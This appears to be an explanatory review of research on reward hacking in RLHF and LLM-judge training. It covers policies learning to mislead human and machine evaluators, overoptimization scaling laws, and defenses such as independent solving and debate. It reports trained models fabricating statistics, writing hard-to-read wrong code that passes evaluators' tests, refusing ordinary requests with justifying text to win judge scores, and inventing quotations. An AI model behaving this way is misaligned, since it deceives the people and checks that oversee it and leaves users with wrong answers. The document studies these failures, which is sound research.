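The reading task came from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a collection of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The policy picked one and wrote an argument for it. In the programming task, the policy wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct if it passed all the official tests, an average of 34 per problem.

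Wen and colleagues trained two policies for the reading task, each against a different reward model. One was a general reward model trained on users' choices on Chatbot Arena. The other was a task-specific model trained on verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected from people who had unlimited time to judge arguments about stories.

For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest official tests. This rule imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people. So only one of the three rewards came from people's preferences between answers, and the programming reward used no human labels.

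People judged the model's answers from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

### More approval without more correct answers

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three setups, but people approved more answers and made more mistakes.

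| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The paper's headline increases of 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming are in percentage points and come from the last row. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the rise.

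Training appears to have made right and wrong answers harder for people to tell apart. If better-written answers had simply made people more lenient, they would have approved more right answers too. Approving a wrong answer adds a mistake, and approving a right one removes a mistake. In programming, approvals rose by 14.3 points and mistakes by 14.4, so if the share of correct programs stayed the same, nearly all the additional approvals were of wrong programs. With the task-specific reward model, the same arithmetic implies that approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approvals of right answers fell by about five.

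The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two reading setups, and for nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the result either. The programmers also spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies with true correctness as the reward. Those policies gave more correct answers, and people's false positive rate rose much less. In the reading task, the policies' arguments were often unconvincing and left evaluators unsure, presumably because the reward did not depend on the argument. The reward, rather than reinforcement learning as such, therefore probably made errors convincing.

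Rewarding correctness alone can make answers harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model this way on grade-school mathematics. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the final answers were still right. People given 45 seconds per solution judged these solutions less accurately than the original model's.

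### How the wrong answers changed

Before training, the reading policy's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to catch. Some switched from defending one option to defending the other, and others cited invented evidence that was irrelevant or made no sense. The trained policies still invented evidence, but it fitted the answer better. In a question about free access to academic journals, a trained policy supported the wrong option with what Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated statistics, and an evaluator agreed, citing the statistics as a reason. The trained policies also selected real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, kept their arguments consistent, and made subtler errors about cause and effect.

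After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while those written before training typically failed the first. The later programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job). Evaluators who couldn't follow a program had to rely on their tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the evaluator recognized the earlier one as wrong, though it passed 58.3% of the official tests, but accepted the later one, which passed 26.8%.

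### From the reward to people

During training, these policies' rewards came from a reward model or from two software tests, and people judged the answers only afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that training on a machine-computed reward can lead people to misjudge answers, but it doesn't show that people and reward models are equally exploitable. Wen and colleagues don't report how often the reward models accepted the same wrong answers. Comparing the two would also have required a policy trained for just as long on people's own verdicts. Collecting even one three-minute verdict for each of the 8,525 reading questions used in training would have taken over 400 hours, compared with 150 for their whole human study.

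Other experiments also found that errors carry over. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on the verdicts of a language model that played the customer. One assistant learned from verdicts given right after the conversation, and another from verdicts given after the simulated customer had learned more about the purchase. Then 200 people each shopped with one of the assistants and could not see the products' features for themselves.

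| | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained on verdicts after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally until they found out what they had bought. The human study had no untrained assistant for comparison, so it can't show how much worse training on immediate verdicts made the advice. In the simulations, though, that training raised the customer's ratings while the real value of the purchases fell. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but unverified claims, empty rhetoric and misleading half-truths became more common in a shopping test.

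Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write wrong solutions that a much smaller model would accept. Over several rounds of training, people also became worse at spotting the errors, though they still caught a fairly high share. The study was a pilot with design flaws, and its model was rewarded specifically for deceiving, whereas Wen and colleagues did not instruct their models to deceive.

A policy can learn to exploit errors that a reward model makes but people do not, as *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) showed. The paper trained policies to different degrees against a reward model fitted to people's choices between summaries. A little training improved the summaries in people's judgment. With much more training, the reward model's scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

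The difference may depend partly on what people can check. Someone who has the original post can see that a summary is bad, but a shopper who can't see a television's specifications has to trust the assistant. The difference probably also depends on how heavily the policy is trained. A moderately trained policy may exploit human tastes that the reward model has learned, while a heavily trained one may produce strange text that only the reward model scores highly.

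In none of these experiments did people supply the reward directly while a policy adapted to them over many rounds.

### What the reward models never received

The most serious objection to Wen and colleagues' result is that the reward models for the reading task were not given the passage. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code, reran part of the experiment, and found that these models received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument. Without the passage, a reward model can't check a quotation, so it can reward little besides plausibility.

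The policy received only the beginning of each passage, fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged that about 86 to 88% of these shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained policy chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, which is right about half the time when there are two options. Since the policy usually couldn't find the right answer, it could earn a higher reward mainly by arguing more persuasively.

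Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the policy and the general reward model, which required a newer model, Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the other changes but removed most of the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passage accounts for most of the improvement. Even without the full passage, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline also depended on the older model or its prompt.

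They didn't repeat the human study, so the remaining wrong answers might still have become more convincing. Even then, the harm would be smaller. If people accepted 70% of the wrong answers, as they did in the original experiment, they would accept about 20 of the 28 wrong answers in every 100. In that experiment, the figure was roughly 22 before training and 35 after it.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, presents both research teams' sides of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues reply that they withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate a rater with no time to check a long document, and that shortened inputs are common in training software. The first point has some merit, because real raters often judge claims they can't check. But Wen and colleagues' paper presents the setup as standard RLHF and doesn't mention that the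 reward models lacked the passage. The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment also lacked the story, but software marked which quotations were genuine.

The programming result has a milder version of the same problem. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs couldn't exceed 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that task, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. But they argue that Wen and colleagues' experiment reveals little about how strong the effect is when raters and policies have the information they need.

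### Skill, pay and time

The people in Wen and colleagues' study were probably more careful than typical raters. Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, then dropped those who did badly in a trial, including readers who agreed with whatever the model argued. Most of the readers described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, and the programmers were experienced in Python. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

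The programmers' pay rewarded confidence too strongly. At full confidence, a correct verdict earned $9 and a wrong one $1. At 75% confidence, they earned $4 and $2, and "unsure" earned $2. Someone with an even chance of being right would therefore make $5 on average by claiming certainty and $3 by claiming 75%. This may have discouraged "unsure", which the study counted as a rejection, and so raised the false positive rate. But the pay was the same before and after training, so it doesn't readily explain why the rate increased after training.

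Time was a bigger limitation, at least for the readers. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) estimates that one of these stories takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. In three minutes, they could search for a quotation but not follow the whole story. They were wrong more than 40% of the time even before the model was trained on human preferences.

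Wen and colleagues didn't test longer time limits, but other studies measured how much time and help affect accuracy on the original four-option questions, where random guessing is right 25% of the time.

| Conditions | Average person | Vote of several people |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes, alone | 48.6% | 50.0% |
| Five minutes, with a chatbot | 76.8% | 86.0% |
| No time limit | Not reported | 93.5% |

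The first two rows come from Bowman and colleagues and the last from Pang and colleagues. The chatbot had the story and was right at most 67% of the time by itself, so people using the chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. People learned to ask it for quotations and then look for those in the text. Voting barely helped people who worked alone, probably because many were guessing, but it added nine points when they had the chatbot.

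These figures come from only four people, after Bowman and colleagues excluded a fast reader who scored 89% alone. The chatbot also had no assigned answer to defend. A model trained to sound convincing could help people less, and even this chatbot sometimes persuaded them of false claims.

Giving raters more time to read doesn't have to raise the cost of each verdict. Pang and colleagues had workers read a passage once and then answer all 20 questions about it, which took 50 to 60 minutes. That is about three minutes per question, the same as Wen and colleagues allowed, and the pay averaged about 73 cents per question. A long session might tire people, and these workers didn't face misleading arguments, but they could answer from the whole passage.

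Better tests would probably help evaluators judge programs more than extra time would. They used more than nine of their ten minutes and wrote only a handful of tests, while the official sets had 34 on average. Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, but it did little better than guessing on their model's programs. A similar detector had been almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it.

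## Training a model against a fixed machine judge

Judging is harder for a fixed machine that supplies the reward throughout training, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, than for a rater in a one-off test. Each of Yixin Liu and colleagues' longest runs had 1,200 steps of 1,024 answers, which required about 1.2 million verdicts. If people took three minutes per verdict, the time Wen and colleagues gave their readers, one run would require about 61,000 hours, or some 30 years of full-time work for one person.

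Training on this many answers exposes weaknesses in the judge that an ordinary test would miss. Suppose a judge always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, and the policy produces it once in 1,000 attempts. A test on 500 of the policy's answers has a 61% chance of containing no example. A run of 1.2 million answers would contain about 1,200 even if training didn't make them more common, and each one would earn a reward. A person might grow suspicious after seeing the same trick 40 times, but a fixed judge scores each answer without any record of the earlier ones.

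### Scores that keep rising after quality has peaked

The 2020 summarization experiment showed that people can like a policy's output less even as the reward model's score rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and most later work on overoptimization starts from their result.

One study used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements it needed. It treated this model's scores as the true quality. It then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's choices and optimized policies against the smaller models. As optimization continued, the large model's scores first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept climbing.

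One of their two optimization methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The true gain from this method closely followed the formula

gain = d × (α − βd).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized policy's answers have moved from the original policy's. α is the initial rate of improvement in quality, and β determines how quickly the reward model's errors cancel that improvement. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.2, the best distance would be 2.5, which corresponds to picking from about 1,400 answers. For reinforcement learning, the formula has the logarithm of d inside the brackets instead of d.

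Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any that the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, it may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Random error in the scores can't explain the fall, because choosing higher-scoring answers would still improve quality, only by less than the scores suggest. If true quality and the reward model's error vary equally, an answer that scores two points above average will typically be only one point better than average.

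Reward models withstood more optimization when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. Surprisingly, a larger policy did not overoptimize the reward model more than a smaller one, though the experiment compared only two policy sizes.

More data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain can't exceed

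σ × √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)),

where M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling from about 3.9σ to 5.2σ. That is 300 times the data for a third more improvement. Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in the role of people, fit the predicted pattern closely.

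In both studies, the model that defined the truth also produced the labels. Gao and colleagues point out that human raters introduce a further problem, because they sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. A reward model that fitted their labels perfectly would still teach the policy to produce such answers.

### When most of the policy's answers are wrong

A policy can also exploit an LLM judge, even though developers don't have to train the judge on human labels. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school math problems and judge its own answers without an answer key. Training then favored the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The model had to answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy to about 21%. Zhou tracked the true accuracy with a key the model never saw.

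The difference between what such a judge accepts and what is correct follows from its two error rates. Let a be the policy's accuracy, FPR the judge's false positive rate and FNR its false negative rate, the share of right answers it rejects. The judge accepts a share 1 − FNR of the right answers and a share FPR of the wrong ones, so

pass rate = a × (1 − FNR) + (1 − a) × FPR.

Subtracting a from both sides gives

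pass rate − a = (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR.

Before training, the accuracy was 0.209 and the false positive rate 0.651. The true positive rate was 0.964, which makes the false negative rate 0.036. The gap was therefore

0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 ≈ 0.515 − 0.008 = 0.507.

Before training, the judge passed about 72% of the answers, though only 21% were right. Training raised the pass rate to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

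The gap can never exceed 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong, and training brought it to 0.735 out of a possible 0.80. The same judge would have looked fairly reliable with a better policy, because at 90% accuracy and the same error rates, the initial gap would have been only 0.03. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap after training was 0.09. The danger is greatest on tasks the policy usually gets wrong, which are also where a developer most needs a reliable judge.

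The answers had become more convincing. Zhou tested the original judge, unchanged, on 128 questions, and its false positive rate rose from 65% on the earlier answers to 89% on the later ones. The later wrong answers it accepted were shorter than the earlier ones and tidily structured, but their arithmetic was wrong. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's pass rate hardly changed and accuracy rose by about three points.

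Rad and colleagues' simplest model predicts that wrong answers disappear whenever Youden's index is above zero. Here the index began at 0.31, yet accuracy did not improve. Their model assumes the index stays constant, but training shifted the policy towards the wrong answers this judge was most likely to accept, and the index fell to 0.06.

When Gemma-3-12B was both policy and judge, training inflated the pass rate in three of five runs but not in the other two.

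### Errors that fool other judges

Checking the answers with a different model seems an obvious precaution. Zhou tried it, with these results from one run:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

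No policy had trained against the Llama, Gemma or larger Qwen judge, but all three accepted more of the wrong answers produced later in training. If the three judges in the last row had made independent mistakes, they would have unanimously accepted about 47% of the wrong answers after training. They accepted 55%, so they shared some blind spots.

Using the three judges' unanimous verdict as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the training, rose from 56% to 85%. Voting improved people's accuracy in Carro and colleagues' debates, but it didn't help here because these judges shared too many errors.

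*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) likewise finds that a jury of judges passes on its members' shared weaknesses to the model trained on its verdicts. It also describes how a judge's tendency can become a rule in the trained model, much as a reward model can turn a mild human preference for lists into a consistent one. If all the judges tend to mark down a certain kind of answer, the trained model may refuse to give that kind of answer at all.

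Errors don't always spread this easily between judges. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found that wrong answers that fooled a Qwen judge with 1.5 billion parameters had almost no extra success with a Llama judge. Those that fooled Qwen judges with 3 or 7 billion parameters partly carried over. Perhaps an error has to be convincing in general to fool a better judge, although the kinds of mistakes didn't clearly differ between judges.

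### Why some judges fail sooner

Wang mainly asked whether a judge fails because the policy is too capable for it or because the judge itself is poor. Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, in 12 combinations of policy and judge. The table shows the results for the smaller policy. The second column is the chance that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. For a fair comparison, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of right answers. The last column is the estimated number of steps until the false positive rate rose halfway from its starting value to 100%.

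| Judge | Ranks right above wrong | False positive rate at start | In steps 101–150 | Steps to halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74% | 45% | 99% | 19 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 76% | 43% | 99% | 19 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76% | 45% | 91% | 39 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 83% | 27% | 89% | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 28% | 76% | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84% | 27% | 86% | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 16% | 47% | 192 |

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training generally accepted fewer wrong answers by the end of it, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across all 12 combinations. The relation is loose, since Llama-3.1-8B resisted exploitation for longer than Qwen2.5-3B despite an almost identical starting score. Lyu and colleagues, by contrast, found that policies exploited the more accurate of two judges more often. Testing a judge before training gives developers some idea of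 how it will do, but they can't rely on the result.

The size of the judge's advantage over the policy explained less. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a bigger advantage over the small policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one, yet it reached the halfway point 3.5 times sooner. Wang cautions that 12 combinations are too few to formally separate the two explanations. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems as the policy did, so the study hardly tests a weak judge with a much stronger policy.

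None of the 12 combinations raised average accuracy on new problems by more than four points, and with some judges accuracy collapsed. With OLMo-2-1B as the judge, it fell from 33% to 2% while the share of the policy's answers that the judge accepted rose from 62% to 100%. Rewarding correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so the judges may not be the reason it failed to improve, though they probably caused the collapse.

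### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu and colleagues seemed at first to have found a judge that was much harder to fool. They treated the 0 to 9 scores given by gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as correct and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate them. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

Policies trained against the judges without reasoning followed the pattern that Gao and colleagues described. Most eventually got nearly perfect scores from the judge used in training, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell, and using a larger judge only delayed the fall. For policies trained against the reasoning judges, scores from gpt-oss-120b rose as well, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

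When the researchers read the answers, they found that one policy, built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that made the refusal look justified. It did this consistently in more than 100 examples. GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment, still chose its output over that of Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons, which placed the policy above several far stronger models. The instructions to gpt-oss-120b already contained rules against manipulation, and adding more specific ones did not solve the problem.

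So the rising scores from gpt-oss-120b didn't mean that the answers had improved. Gao and colleagues' method assumes that the policy can't fool the model used as the standard, but here it did. This also makes some of the study's other results hard to interpret. Judges that reasoned at greater length produced policies that gpt-oss-120b scored higher, but those policies may just have been better at deceiving it. The reasoning judges produced high-scoring policies only if they had learned from gpt-oss-120b's own written reasoning. They may have picked up its weaknesses along with its standards, in which case answers that fooled them would also tend to fool gpt-oss-120b.

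The people who read these answers saw through them, but these readers were researchers looking for reward hacking, and the policy had never trained on their verdicts.

### Retraining the judge and restraining the policy

Developers can often repair a weakness once they know about it. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) retrained judges on nearly empty answers marked as wrong, which brought false positives on such answers close to zero. A fluent solution with one arithmetic error is harder to guard against this way, because the next model trained against the judge may learn to make a different mistake that looks just as plausible.

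Developers can also collect fresh labels during training and update the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the optimization into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds β × d × ln k to the true quality. Each doubling of the rounds adds the same amount, so going from eight rounds to 16 helps only as much as going from one to two. They derived this formula from their curves under simplifying assumptions and didn't test it.

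A case at OpenAI shows how long it can take to fix a flawed reward signal. A reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality happened to favor metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, as The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, and further training spread the habit to other modes. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company removed the reward signal and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. A less obvious flaw, such as a subtle error in a proof, would be harder to notice.

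Another approach is to leave the judge alone and keep the policy from moving too far, usually with a penalty on KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had about the same effect as stopping early, and Liu and colleagues found that it did not prevent reward hacking. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that this penalty and one on large gradients each improved results on grade-school mathematics. Without either penalty, the policy learned to fool a small judge with stray brackets and formatting tags, even though the judge had the true answer in its prompt. The benefit of such penalties seems to depend on the setup.

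### Solving the problem before seeing whether the answer fits

Zhou's most effective defense required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to accept only a match. This cut the false positive rate on the trained policy's errors to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. Telling the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if uncertain had still left the rate at 71.9%, apparently because the policy's answer influenced the judge's own solution.

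A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false positive rate can't exceed the share of those problems it gets wrong, here about 7%. The defense also held up during training, when a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer accepted none of the about 380 wrong answers in the audits. However, the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed nearly flat, so a judge that was hard to fool wasn't enough to improve it.

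Attempting a problem before judging answers to it doesn't help a judge that can't solve it. In a programming test that involved no training, Zhou had a judge choose among 16 programs for each problem and measured how far its pass rate exceeded the share that worked. Attempting the problem first reduced this gap from 38 to 23 percentage points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

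Having the judge solve each problem first also limits what the policy can learn. If the policy correctly solves a problem that the judge gets wrong, the judge marks it down, much as GPT-4o rejected answers that matched the answer key when the key conflicted with its own belief. The method therefore suits judges that are at least as capable as the policy, and questions with short, easily compared answers rather than essays.

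### Adding a critic

Debate is meant for that situation, since a critic as capable as the policy can point out mistakes that the judge would miss. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate at Google DeepMind on hard competition-style mathematics. The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the fixed judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In plain RLAIF, the judge read only the policy's solution. In debate training, the policy also played a critic, which earned more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution.

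The measure of the judge's discrimination was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated to it. In plain RLAIF, the coefficient declined steadily. The policy learned to write in an authoritative tone and to add comments that imitated the judge, and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, although the judge had not changed. Accuracy peaked and then fell. With debate, the judge maintained its discrimination for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

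| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Plain RLAIF | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Reward for true answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap to training on true answers, but the gain is only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues reasonably put more weight on the stability, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

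Slower training may account for some of that stability. The debate runs used a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. But slower training probably isn't the whole explanation, because debate also helped when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further.

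The critic can also exploit the judge. Without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless the players have such limits. Even with limits, the critic learned to quibble over wording, despite instructions to confirm correct solutions. With the weakened judge, it also invented quotations.

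Other experiments also had mixed results. In *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, another debate-training study from 2026, solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* selected from up to 20 answers instead of training the model. Selecting for the judge's approval alone lowered accuracy, and adding a round of criticism removed this effect, but the test covered only ten programming questions.

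*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a judge, without training any of the models. The critic helped in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, mainly by cutting the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking them.

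### The same pressure on people

These experiments show that a policy can learn to exploit a fixed machine judge, sometimes very quickly. They don't show that exploiting people would take longer, because none of them trained a policy against human raters in the same way.

A full-scale comparison would take an unrealistic 61,000 hours, but these judges often failed long before a million verdicts. Zhou's training used 128 questions per round with four answers to each, or about 1,000 verdicts in two rounds. In Wang's runs, with 64 answers per step, the weakest judges were halfway to accepting everything after about 1,200 answers and the strongest after about 12,000. At three minutes per answer, people would need about 60 hours to judge the smaller number and 600 hours to judge the larger. The 60-hour test would take less time than Wen and colleagues' human study.

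Grade-school mathematics would be a poor task for such an experiment, since most adults could solve the problems first. On harder questions, people might discuss a suspicious pattern with each other or change their standards partway through, which a fixed judge can't do.
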